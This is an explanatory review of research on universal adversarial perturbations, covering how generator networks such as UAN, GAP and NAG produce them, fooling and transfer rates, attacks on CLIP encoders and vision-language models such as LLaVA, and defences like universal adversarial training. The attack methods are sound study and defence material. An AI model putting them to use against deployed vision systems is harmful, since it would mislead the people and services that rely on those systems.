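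Their explanation fits the transfer results. The perturbation for VGG-19 fooled 60% of images on VGG-16 and 47% on ResNet-50, more than the perturbations computed on those networks did. Many of the perturbations contain edge-like patterns, and the researchers suggest that these confuse the edge detection that image networks share. But stretching one layer is evidently not the most effective way to change labels, since a feature-based method in the survey's comparison fooled more than 94% of images on both VGG networks.

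Perturbations can also work by weakening a model's internal signals. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) studied three models that answer questions about images. As their attacks progressed, the signals inside the models shifted toward the directions that the next operation weakens most, so the models lost information about the image. An attack designed to increase this shift did more damage than six others. Each perturbation was made for a single input, and it is unclear whether universal ones have the same effect.

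### The perturbation as a pattern in its own right

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue that the network recognises features in a universal perturbation, while the image acts as noise. This reverses the usual view of a perturbation as noise added to an image.

They gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 labels for each. They then calculated how closely the scores for the sum correlated with those for each part. To check the method, they first applied it to sums of two ordinary images. When the network gave the sum the label of one of the two images, that image had the higher correlation in 96% of cases.

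For a universal perturbation designed to make VGG-19 label images "sea lion", the network's scores for the perturbed image correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the original image. The pattern was similar but weaker when the perturbation had no target label. With per-input perturbations, the scores for the perturbed image correlated more strongly with those for the original image than with those for the perturbation, even though the label changed. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that the most common label after an attack was also the network's label for the perturbation alone.

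If images only act as noise, it shouldn't matter much which images the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations from ImageNet and from three unrelated collections, one containing only scenes. With each of the four, GoogLeNet assigned the target label to between 58.9% and 60.0% of test images, averaged over eight targets. But plain white images and random noise worked less well, so natural images contribute more than an arbitrary background would.

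The features were also specific to the network. Except between the two VGG networks, the "sea lion" perturbations changed 35% to 60% of labels on other networks, but at most 1.6% of images became "sea lion". A perturbation can evidently disrupt a second network without that network recognising the intended object in it.

The correlations show that the perturbation dominates, but they don't explain how something so faint can dominate. A later paper, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), attributes this to networks being highly sensitive to high-frequency content, meaning fine detail that changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

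### Are these the features that networks rely on?

Jetley and colleagues connect the geometric and feature-based explanations. They kept only the images' components along the most curved directions. In many cases, the networks still classified the images well with relatively few of these directions, whereas the flattest directions were of little use. This suggests that networks are vulnerable along the most curved directions because they use them to recognise objects. Jetley and colleagues also recovered equivalent directions from a collection of DeepFool pushes, without measuring curvature.

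If the network uses these directions to classify images, a defence that discards them should also make it less accurate. One test on AlexNet shrank images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Existing per-input perturbations then fooled about 42% of images, down from 100%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from about 58% to 48%. Perturbations ten times as large, still small compared with the images, fooled 88%.

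Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested more directly how much useful information the perturbations contain. They used ten broad ImageNet classes, such as birds and trucks, and gave each perturbation a target class. When they cut small patches from the universal perturbations, the patches that fooled the network most effectively were also the ones in which people could best recognise the target. Universal perturbations still had some effect when shifted horizontally or vertically, whereas per-input perturbations did no better than chance once shifted by more than eight pixels. Both results support the view that universal perturbations contain features of their own.

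Park and colleagues then gave images random new labels and added to each image a perturbation aimed at its new label, so that only the perturbations could help a network predict the labels. A network trained on images with per-input perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with only 23.2% for one trained on images with universal perturbations. Random guessing would give 10%. Generally, the more images they used to compute each perturbation, the less the new network learned from it. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks than per-input ones.

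Differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that networks classify images along the same directions that make them vulnerable. Jetley and colleagues kept many directions at once and used networks that had already learned to combine them, while Park and colleagues trained new networks on the perturbations alone. A universal perturbation may contain a few patterns that strongly affect one network but are a poor guide to what real birds or trucks look like.

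## Networks trained to generate universal perturbations

The 2016 algorithm produces one perturbation per run, and getting another requires shuffling the photographs and running it again. In December 2017, three groups published papers within four days of each other that instead trained a second neural network, the generator, to output perturbations. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, called theirs a universal adversarial network (UAN). Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) introduced GAP in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues introduced *NAG*, short for "network for adversary generation".

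### The shared design

The generator's input is noise, either a short list of random numbers or a random pattern the size of an image. From this it computes one number for every pixel value. A scaling step makes the result fit the budget, and the training program adds it to a batch of photographs, cutting off any values outside the valid pixel range. The victim then classifies the photographs, and a loss function turns its outputs into a single number that falls as the perturbation does more damage. Training searches for the generator weights θ that make this loss as small as possible:

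$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} L\Big(f\big(x_i + s(G_\theta(z))\big)\Big)$$

Here z is the noise, G the generator, s the scaling step, f the victim and x₁ to x_B the photographs in the batch. The gradient of the loss passes back through the victim to the generator, but training changes only the generator's weights. Because z doesn't depend on the photographs, neither does the resulting perturbation.

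The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce realistic pictures by competing with a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell them from real ones. A GAN needs real examples, but nobody has a collection of universal perturbations to imitate, so the three groups replaced the discriminator with the frozen victim. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried keeping a discriminator alongside the victim, but got worse results.

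### One training step in numbers

This example uses the earlier two-label classifier, whose score is 3 times the first pixel value plus 4 times the second. The batch contains three images that score 2, 4 and −6, so the first two have the positive label and the third has the negative one. The generator multiplies a fixed noise value of 2 by each of two weights, which start at 0.1 and −0.1. The budget is 0.5 per pixel value.

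1. The generator outputs (0.2, −0.2). This is within the budget, so the scaling step leaves it alone.
2. The perturbation shifts every score by 3 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.2. The scores are now 1.8, 3.8 and −6.2, and no label has changed.
3. The loss is the average margin by which the images keep their labels, (1.8 + 3.8 + 6.2) / 3, or about 3.93.
4. Raising the pixel values increases the first two margins at the rates (3, 4) and reduces the third at the same rates. The average gradient is (1, 1.33). The generator multiplies its weights by 2, so the gradient for the weights is (2, 2.67).
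5. With a step size of 0.15, the weights fall by 0.3 and 0.4, to −0.2 and −0.5. The victim's own weights, 3 and 4, stay the same.

The generator now outputs (−0.4, −1.0), which is twice the budget, so the scaling step halves it to (−0.2, −0.5). This shifts every score by −2.6, to −0.6, 1.4 and −8.6. The first image's label has changed, and the second's is close to changing. The third's is further from changing than before, because its score would have to rise and the perturbation lowers every score. Even so, the average loss has fallen to 3.13.

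Real generators are far larger. For ImageNet, the UAN has to output 150,528 values, and its last layer alone has about 154 million weights. If the noise is fixed, all these weights produce a single perturbation, which an attacker could also adjust directly, pixel by pixel. The generator adds a new capability when it produces different perturbations from different noise.

### Three generators and their losses

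The UAN takes in 100 random numbers from a normal distribution. Five layers enlarge them step by step into a small picture, and three more turn this into a perturbation of the right size. Training starts with perturbations at about a tenth of the budget and increases their size whenever the loss stops falling. The loss is

$$L_{\text{UAN}} = \max\Big\{\log p_c - \max_{i\neq c}\log p_i,\; 0\Big\} + \alpha\,\|\delta\|_p$$

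where δ is the scaled perturbation, c the victim's label for the clean image and p_i the probability it gives to label i after the perturbation. If the original label has a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, the first term is log 2, or about 0.69. Once another label leads, the term is zero and the image no longer affects the training. The second term rewards small perturbations. GAP and NAG leave it out and rely on the scaling step alone.

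GAP's noise is a random pattern as large as the image, drawn once and then fixed. The generator is one of two networks that other researchers had designed for turning one picture into another, a U-Net for the l-2 budget and a ResNet generator for the l-infinity budget. Its main loss uses the cross-entropy, H = −log p_y, where y is the correct label:

$$L_{\text{GAP}} = -\log H$$

Because of the extra logarithm, doubling H always lowers the loss by the same amount, whether the probability of the correct label falls from 90% to 81% or from 1% to 0.01%. Without it, the second change would lower the loss far more than the first, and the generator could reduce its loss by focusing on images that the victim already misclassified. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried pushing each image towards the label that the victim considered least likely, with similar results.

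NAG starts from only ten random numbers between −1 and 1. Its last layer squeezes every output value into the range from −10 to 10, so the perturbation always fits an l-infinity budget of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The fooling part of its loss is

$$L_f = -\log(1 - p_c)$$

This is about 2.3 when the original label has a probability of 90%, and about 0.1 once that probability falls to 10%. NAG adds a second part to make the perturbations differ from each other.

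### Fooling rates compared with the 2016 algorithm

For GAP and NAG, a direct comparison with the 2016 paper is possible wherever the network, norm and budget match. All the figures below are fooling rates in per cent on the ImageNet validation set, with budgets of 10 (l-infinity) and 2,000 (l-2):

| Network and norm | 2016 paper | GAP | NAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F, l-infinity | 93.7 | – | 94.1 |
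| CaffeNet, l-infinity | 93.3 | – | 96.4 |
| GoogLeNet, l-infinity | 78.9 | – | 90.4 |
| VGG-16, l-infinity | 78.3 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| VGG-19, l-infinity | 77.8 | 80.1 | 83.8 |
| ResNet-152, l-infinity | 84.0 | – | 87.2 |
| VGG-16, l-2 | 90.3 | 93.9 | – |
| VGG-19, l-2 | 84.5 | 94.9 | – |
| ResNet-152, l-2 | 88.5 | 79.5 | – |

The generators usually did better than the 2016 algorithm, but GAP was 9 percentage points behind it on ResNet-152. NAG's clearest gain was on GoogLeNet, while its results on VGG-F and VGG-16 were about the same as in 2016. NAG's figures are averages over 100 perturbations per network, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Reruns of the 2016 algorithm differed from the original results by much more than that, so a gap of a few points is little evidence that one method is better. GAP also fooled Inception-v3 on 82.7% of images, but the 2016 paper didn't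 test this network.

NAG used 10,000 training images, as the 2016 experiment did. Its fooling rate on ResNet-152 was 61.5% with 1,000 images and 91.2% with 50,000.

Hayes and Danezis reported error rates, the share of perturbed images with a wrong label, which include images that the victim already got wrong without a perturbation. Their figures therefore can't go in the same table. They did rerun the 2016 algorithm as a comparison, with the same budgets. They split the ImageNet validation set into 40,000 images for training the generator and 10,000 for testing it. The error rates on the test images, in per cent, were:

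| Victim | No perturbation | UAN, l-infinity | 2016 rerun, l-infinity | UAN, l-2 | 2016 rerun, l-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.0 | 84.6 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.6 | 88.1 | 87.9 | 91.4 | 90.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.8 | 77.1 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 77.1 |

The UAN outperformed the older algorithm in the l-infinity results, including by 7 to 9 percentage points on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. With the l-2 budget, the older algorithm had the higher error rate on four of the six victims, so the paper's claim that the UAN consistently outperforms it is true only of the l-infinity results. The paper's appendix also compares the UAN with GAP and NAG, but it uses error rates for the UAN and fooling rates for the other two, so it doesn't show which of the three is best.

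### Different perturbations from one generator

A generator can minimise a fooling loss by producing the same perturbation whatever the noise, since one good perturbation is enough. NAG's diversity term discourages this. Each image in the batch gets its own perturbation, made from its own noise. The training program then shuffles the perturbations so that each image also gets a second one, and it compares the victim's probabilities for the two versions:

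$$L_d = -\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n+\delta_n),\, f(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big)$$

Here δ_n is the first perturbation for image n, δ_n′ is the second, and d is the cosine distance. If both perturbations make the classifier label a photograph as an otter with near certainty, the distance is close to 0. If one makes it choose otter and the other dome, the distance is close to 1 and the loss falls. The total loss is L_f + λL_d, with λ normally set to 1.

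Mopuri and colleagues measured diversity by the number of labels that make up 95% of the victim's predictions. On VGG-F, NAG raised this from the 2016 algorithm's 173 to 257. Some labels still stood out, chiefly jigsaw puzzle, maypole, otter, dome and electric fan. Changing λ for a generator trained against ResNet-50 showed a trade-off:

| Weight of the diversity term (λ) | Fooling rate | Labels making up 95% of predictions |
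|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

This measure concerns the labels, not the perturbations. For NAG on VGG-F, it used the label distribution averaged over ten perturbations, so it would also be high if each perturbation led to its own small set of labels. No run set λ to zero, so it is hard to tell how much of the diversity comes from the extra term and how much from the rest of the design.

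One argument for a diversity term is the claim that the 2016 algorithm keeps finding very similar perturbations. The perturbations look alike, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that they were nearly perpendicular as vectors. Similarly, a striped pattern shifted by a quarter of the distance between stripes looks the same to a person but is perpendicular to the original. Whether perturbations count as diverse therefore depends on whether one compares their appearance, their pixel values or the labels they lead to.

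Mopuri and colleagues also used NAG to generate perturbations from ten points on the line between two noise vectors. The pattern changed smoothly from each point to the next, and the fooling rate remained high. This suggests that at least some of a network's many universal perturbations form a continuous family.

The UAN has no diversity term but still produced different perturbations. The structural similarity between two of its outputs for ImageNet, where 1 means identical, never exceeded 0.8 during training. This variety barely weakened the attack, since on three CIFAR-10 classifiers a UAN trained with varying noise caused error rates within one percentage point of those from a UAN trained with a single fixed noise vector.

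Retraining a classifier on perturbations from a universal adversarial network (UAN) made it more resistant, but not safe. Hayes and Danezis alternated 20 times between training a UAN and retraining a VGG-19 classifier on its output. Each time, the retrained classifier handled the existing perturbations almost perfectly, but a new UAN then found others that fooled it. The attack's success fell by only 25% between the first and last rounds.

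### Chosen labels and several victims

A generator trained with a different loss can push every image towards one chosen label. Poursaeed and colleagues did this against Inception-v3 with an l-infinity budget of 10. Their perturbation for "soccer ball" made the network give that label to 74.1% of validation images, and the one for "finch" succeeded on 61.8%. The average over ten randomly chosen labels was 52.0%. This is much harder than causing any error, because a misclassification counts only if it produces the chosen label. The perturbations contained patterns that resembled the target, and Hayes and Danezis likewise saw golf balls in theirs.

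The same approach works on networks with more complicated outputs, such as segmentation networks, which label each pixel of a picture as, for example, road, car or pedestrian. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a generator to make one such network, FCN-8s, produce the same chosen map of labels for every street scene. With a budget of 10, 92.1% of pixels received the label on the chosen map, compared with 91.0% for an earlier method without a generator. They had to change the generator's loss but not its design. Researchers later trained a similar generator against a game-playing agent.

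Training a generator against several victim networks at once only requires adding up their losses. Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator against all seven of their networks, and its perturbations fooled each network on 73.7% to 86.9% of images. The average was 80.1%, compared with 72.6% across the same networks for their best single-victim generator, which was trained against VGG-19.

A fairer test of transfer uses networks that were not used in training. When Mopuri and colleagues trained on four of the networks and tested on the other three, the average fooling rate was 76.4%. The best generator trained on only one of those four reached 71.3%. GAP gained less from training on a second network. Its perturbations fooled ResNet-152 on 54.1% of images when trained on VGG-16 and VGG-19 together, compared with 52.2% for VGG-16 alone, but VGG-19 may have added little because it is so similar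 to VGG-16.

Training one UAN against several classifiers can weaken the attack on some of them. When Hayes and Danezis trained one against three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the error rate on VGG-19 was 49.9%, compared with 66.6% for a separate UAN. They described the results as comparable to those of separate UANs, which is true for the other two classifiers.

Attackers can also do either without a generator. They can adjust a single perturbation directly to reach a target label, as with the "sea lion" perturbations, or alternate between networks, as Kühne and Tödtli did. Unlike these methods, a generator can produce many perturbations after one training run, each in a single pass.

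### The victim's gradients are still necessary

In the worked example, the generator learned which way to move because the gradient contained the victim's weights, 3 and 4. An attacker without those weights can't compute that gradient. Hayes and Danezis therefore describe their attack as white-box, and also assume that the attacker has the victim's training images.

Without that access, the attacker has to train the generator on a surrogate. Both papers give transfer figures for 30 pairs of different networks, and NAG's perturbations transferred better than those from 2016 in 28 of them.

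The perturbations trained on VGG-19 even fooled VGG-16 more often (80.6%) than those trained on VGG-16 itself (77.6%). But the choice of surrogate still mattered a lot. *GENADA* (2026), which trains a generator to attack time-series classifiers, recommends a surrogate trained on the same data as the victim and, ideally, with a similar architecture. An attacker who knows little about the victim may be unable to match either the data or the architecture.

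### Generators that take the image as input

Poursaeed and colleagues also built a second version of GAP, in which the photograph replaces the noise:

$$\delta = s(G(z)) \quad\text{(image-blind)} \qquad\qquad \delta = s(G(x)) \quad\text{(image-conditioned)}$$

An attacker can discard an image-blind generator once it has produced a perturbation, because the same perturbation is added to every image. An image-conditioned generator has to process each image and can produce a different perturbation each time. These perturbations are per-input, even though computing one takes only a single pass through the generator and no gradients from the victim model. GAP took 0.28 milliseconds per image to compute them for Inception-v3 on a graphics card of the time.

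With an l-infinity budget of 10, the two versions of GAP compare as follows:

| Victim and goal | Image-blind | Image-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, any other label | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19, any other label | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception-v3, any other label | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception-v3, chosen label (average of ten) | 52.0% | 89.1% |

Adapting the perturbation to each image helped most when the attack aimed for a chosen label. On VGG-16 it didn't help at all. An image-conditioned generator could in principle at least match a universal perturbation by producing the same output for every image, so the training evidently didn't find the best solution available.

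*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) counts both kinds as universal because a trained generator works for any image. But an image-conditioned generator computes a new perturbation for each image, so the perturbations themselves aren't universal. This matters for an agent that acts over time, because the attacker has to read every frame and compute the perturbation before the agent acts.

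### The 2023 comparison

Most earlier methods combined a new loss with a different training procedure, which made it hard to tell which of the two caused an improvement. Weng and colleagues tested six losses under the same conditions, with 20,000 training images and an l-infinity budget of 10. They used each loss both to adjust one fixed perturbation directly and to train a generator. Their generators took an image as input, so only the direct method produced strictly universal perturbations.

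The table gives average fooling rates in per cent for perturbations trained on ImageNet. The white-box figures cover VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The transfer figures are for perturbations trained on ResNet-50 and tested on four other networks.

| What the loss rewards | Fixed, white-box | Generator, white-box | Fixed, transfer | Generator, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores unlike those for the clean image (cosine) | 96.1 | 95.6 | 71.3 | 73.3 |
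| Low probability for the original label | 94.2 | 99.0 | 59.9 | 77.6 |
| The same, relative to the clean scores | 94.2 | 98.5 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strong activity in the network's layers | 90.0 | 92.2 | 35.1 | 73.7 |
| Another label ahead of the original | 88.3 | 97.9 | 57.0 | 76.1 |
| High probability for the least likely label | 87.9 | 87.8 | 57.3 | 70.5 |

For a fixed perturbation, the cosine loss performed best both on the networks used for training and in transfer. It needs only the victim's scores with and without the perturbation, not the correct labels. The least-likely-label loss, one of the two that GAP used, performed worst in three of the four columns. It targets a more distant label than is necessary to fool the network.

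When the surrogate was ResNet-50, the generators transferred better than the fixed perturbations with every loss. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, however, the fixed perturbation made with the cosine loss reached 64.1%, more than any of the generators. The fixed perturbations also did better in white-box tests where the goal was a chosen label, with success rates of 77% to 78% against 69% to 72% for the generators. Seeing the image evidently helped less than one might expect. The study didn't compare image-blind generators with direct adjustment, so it doesn't show which finds better fixed perturbations.

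### Methods since 2024

*NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) examined two image-conditioned methods and found that each produced nearly identical patterns for every image. For one method, it measured how much the perturbation changed each of the 512 channels in the layer under attack, where a channel responds to one type of pattern. One channel changed greatly, a handful changed moderately and 424 hardly changed. The most affected channels all responded to circular textures, which were also visible in the perturbation. If the pattern hardly depends on the image, one saved output might work almost as well on every image, which would make it a universal perturbation.

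Nakka and Alahi addressed this by training a separate generator for each channel. They trained all 512 briefly, kept the 40 that transferred best and trained those in full. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10, the top-ranked generator fooled 16 convolutional networks on 84.0% of images on average, compared with 59.2% for a GAP generator trained as a baseline. On seven transformers, a newer type of image model, the top-ranked generator averaged only 25.0% and the GAP generator 16.0%. Trying ten generators in turn raised the transformer average to 44.9%, but an image counted as fooled if any of the ten perturbations worked.

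Attacking a layer inside the surrogate, not just its final output, is now a common way to improve transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, finds that this remains highly effective for generators. It also notes that attacks built on diffusion models, which are trained to create realistic images, tend to produce more natural-looking perturbations.

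Image-blind generators are still in use. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, trained one to attack models that match pictures with captions. It turns fixed noise into a perturbation of at most 12 out of 255 for the picture, and a companion generator finds a word to substitute in the caption. During training, the generator also receives the pictures' captions. On ALBEF, the model used for training, the attack caused 90.1% of previously successful searches for a picture's caption to fail, compared with 69.8% for an adapted version of GAP. On another model, TCL, the figures were 62.1% and 22.2%. Some of the gain may come from the changed word, since GAP altered only the picture.

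For ordinary image classifiers, direct optimisation has since surpassed the 2017 generators in fooling rate for a single fixed perturbation. The 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues adjusts the perturbation directly while varying the surrogate's weights and the training images, so that the perturbation doesn't become too specific to either. With the same budget, its fooling rates on VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 were about 3 to 21 percentage points above NAG's. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, use neither a generator nor photographs. They start from random noise and use regions cut from the developing perturbation as training images, which works because the perturbation comes to contain patterns that the network recognises.

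## Later image models and defences

Most of the networks attacked so far are convolutional classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into square tiles and use information from all the tiles to represent each one. Perturbations made for convolutional networks work less well on transformers, as Nakka and Alahi found with their generators. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites other studies that found similar limits. This could be because transformers are harder to fool or because the attackers used the wrong surrogates.

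### One perturbation for many CLIP encoders

Results on CLIP suggest that the surrogates were a large part of the problem. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with those of short phrases, one per label, and picking the closest, so it needs no extra training for a new set of labels.

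Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one perturbation that moves the embedding of any picture as far as possible from where it was:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 12/255} \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)$$

Here f₁ to f_k are the surrogates' image encoders, and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The researchers collected pools of 16, 32 and 64 public encoders. Each optimisation step used a quarter of the pool, favouring the encoders that the perturbation had fooled least so far.

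The victims were nine other CLIP encoders, seven transformers and two convolutional networks. None of them was in the pools, though some had close relatives there, such as a smaller transformer trained on the same data. The success rate is the share of the victim's normal score that it loses, so it isn't the same as a fooling rate. Averaged over the nine victims, the losses in per cent were:

| Perturbation | ImageNet labels | Labels, average of eight datasets | Finding a picture's caption |
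|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues (best earlier method) | 40.4 | 51.6 | 43.8 |
| One surrogate | 31.2 | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Pool of 16 | 56.0 | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| Pool of 32 | 62.8 | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| Pool of 64 | 63.4 | 75.6 | 71.8 |

The researchers computed the perturbations on ImageNet photographs, but the one from the largest pool also removed 89.4% of the accuracy on traffic signs, 80.1% on pictures of food and 87.6% on CIFAR-10. That leaves an accuracy of at most 12.4% on CIFAR-10, hardly better than guessing among its ten classes. The 2016 finding therefore still holds for these models, and one perturbation can work across images, datasets and encoders. On ImageNet, however, the victim models kept more than a third of their accuracy.

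The variety of surrogates matters more than how the attack chooses among them. With the pool of 16, picking encoders at random gave an average loss of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the researchers' selection rule and 48.4% for a single surrogate. The researchers nevertheless describe the criterion behind that rule as the main reason for the attack's success. The type of surrogate also matters, since perturbations computed on transformers worked on convolutional encoders too, but those computed on convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers.

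### Models that take images and text

Many models that answer questions about pictures pass the output of a CLIP-type encoder to a language model. Huang and colleagues added the same perturbation to the inputs of four such models, all small open models from 2023. The attack had not used any of them, nor the task of generating text. The losses in per cent, for the pool of 64, were:

| Model | Caption quality (MSCOCO) | Correct answers (OK-VQA) | Correct answers (VizWiz) |
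|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| BLIP2 | 64.1 | 53.7 | 67.3 |

The perturbation carries over to new tasks, but unevenly. BLIP2's score fell by more than half on all three tests, while MiniGPT-4's barely fell on VizWiz, a set of questions about pictures.

A second version of the attack pushes every picture towards a sentence that the attacker chooses. Across ten such sentences, the CLIP encoders matched an average of 80.4% of pictures to the chosen sentence, and 57.2% on ImageNet. When the chosen sentence was about a great white shark flying over a bridge, LLaVA described a perturbed night-time city view as a shark flying over a city.

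Three papers from 2026 extend the idea to other settings. *LAMP* computes universal perturbations for models that take several images at once, to disrupt the answer without altering every image. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* combines a fixed perturbation for images with a fixed replacement word for texts. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* attacks commercial models whose weights are secret. For each target image, it computes one perturbation, with an example budget of 16/255, intended to make the model treat any image as if it were the target.

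### Training against a perturbation that keeps changing

Retraining a network on ten fixed perturbations did little good in 2016, because the attacker could compute an eleventh. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, update the perturbation throughout training instead. They treat training as a game between the network's weights w and a single perturbation δ:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(w,\, x_i+\delta)$$

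The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that raises the loss ℓ most over all N images, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it. Ordinary adversarial training, which defends against per-input perturbations, has the maximum inside the sum:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell(w,\, x_i+\delta_i)$$

Training against a universal perturbation takes less computation because the perturbation carries over from batch to batch. In ordinary adversarial training, every image needs its own δᵢ, which has to be found again whenever the weights change. A common version takes seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the perturbations for a batch, and one more gradient step to update the weights. A universal perturbation needs only one step per batch to stay up to date, so training takes two gradient computations per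 batch instead of eight. A faster version gets the gradients for the weights and the perturbation from the same computation, and takes hardly longer than non-adversarial training.

Shafahi and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They computed new universal perturbations against each trained network, as an attacker who knows of the defence would. The accuracies in per cent were:

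| Training method | Gradient computations per batch | Clean images | Under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| Per-input, one step (FGSM) | 2 | 91.4 | 51.0 |
| Per-input, seven steps (PGD) | 8 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| Universal | 2 | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| Universal, low-cost | 1 | 93.5 | 86.1 |

Universal training gave the best protection and lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. An attack with the 2016 algorithm did even less damage, leaving accuracy at 93.3%.

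On ImageNet, universal training reduced accuracy on clean images more. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, it raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack and 48.4% on clean images.

Training against universal perturbations also gives little protection against other kinds. When the attacker computed a separate perturbation for each CIFAR-10 image, the accuracy of the network trained this way fell to 17.2%.

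### Ordinary adversarial training

The two formulas imply that a network that withstands every per-input perturbation within a budget also withstands every universal one within that budget. An attacker who may choose a different perturbation for each image can also choose the same one every time. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the network trained with PGD lost only about one point of accuracy to the universal attack, but its weakness was that training had already lowered its clean accuracy by eight points.

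*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise found ordinary adversarial training surprisingly effective against universal perturbations, but not optimised for the trade-off between that protection and accuracy on unperturbed images. The paper proposes shared adversarial training, which uses a closer estimate of the damage a universal perturbation can do.

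*Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) compared defences for ResNet-152 on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 10/255 and an attacker who knew the defended network's gradients. The undefended network's accuracy fell from 79% to 27.0%. An adversarially trained network scored 63.5%, and one with shared adversarial training scored 72.7%, a figure from that method's own paper. In a separate test, half of the images were clean and the rest had perturbations made for the undefended network. The adversarially trained network scored between 77.5% and 77.8% of the normal clean accuracy against every attack. The choice of attack made so little difference that most of the shortfall must come from the network's lower accuracy in general.

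The type of perturbation matters more. Huang and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned against per-input l-infinity perturbations of 2/255. The universal l-infinity perturbation of 12/255 removed only 13.4% and 6.6% of their accuracy. Universal perturbations with a penalty on their l-2 norm removed 58.3% and 27.0%, and a patch removed about 96% from both. These last two attacks had no fixed size limit, so the comparison is not quite even. Huang and colleagues didn't compute any of the perturbations against the fine-tuned encoders, so an attacker who knew of the defence might also do better within the l-infinity limit.

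Some newer defences repair a trained network using a small set of clean images. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that a universal perturbation leaves a few units dominating the network's deeper layers, which fits the idea that the network recognises the perturbation as a pattern in its own right. They altered clean images to produce the same imbalance and trained the network to label them correctly. Across seven networks, the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. But they computed the perturbations before the repair, so these figures don't show how well the repaired network would resist perturbations computed against it.

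### Networks that clean the input

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches it. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, put a second network, the Perturbation Rectifying Network, in front of the classifier. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained the second network on clean and perturbed images so that the classifier would give each image the label it had given the clean version. They generated some of the training perturbations with the 2016 algorithm and combined these to make synthetic ones.

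A separate detector examines what the rectifying network removed. If the removed part looks like a perturbation, the classifier receives the cleaned image. Otherwise, it receives the original. The detector is useful because cleaning unperturbed images can reduce accuracy by one or two per cent.

In tests where half of the images carried an unseen perturbation, the defended GoogLeNet kept up to 97.5% of its clean accuracy. The clean half inflates this figure. In Borkar and colleagues' tests, an undefended CaffeNet scores 59.6% on the same measure, although it labels only 10.9% of perturbed images correctly.

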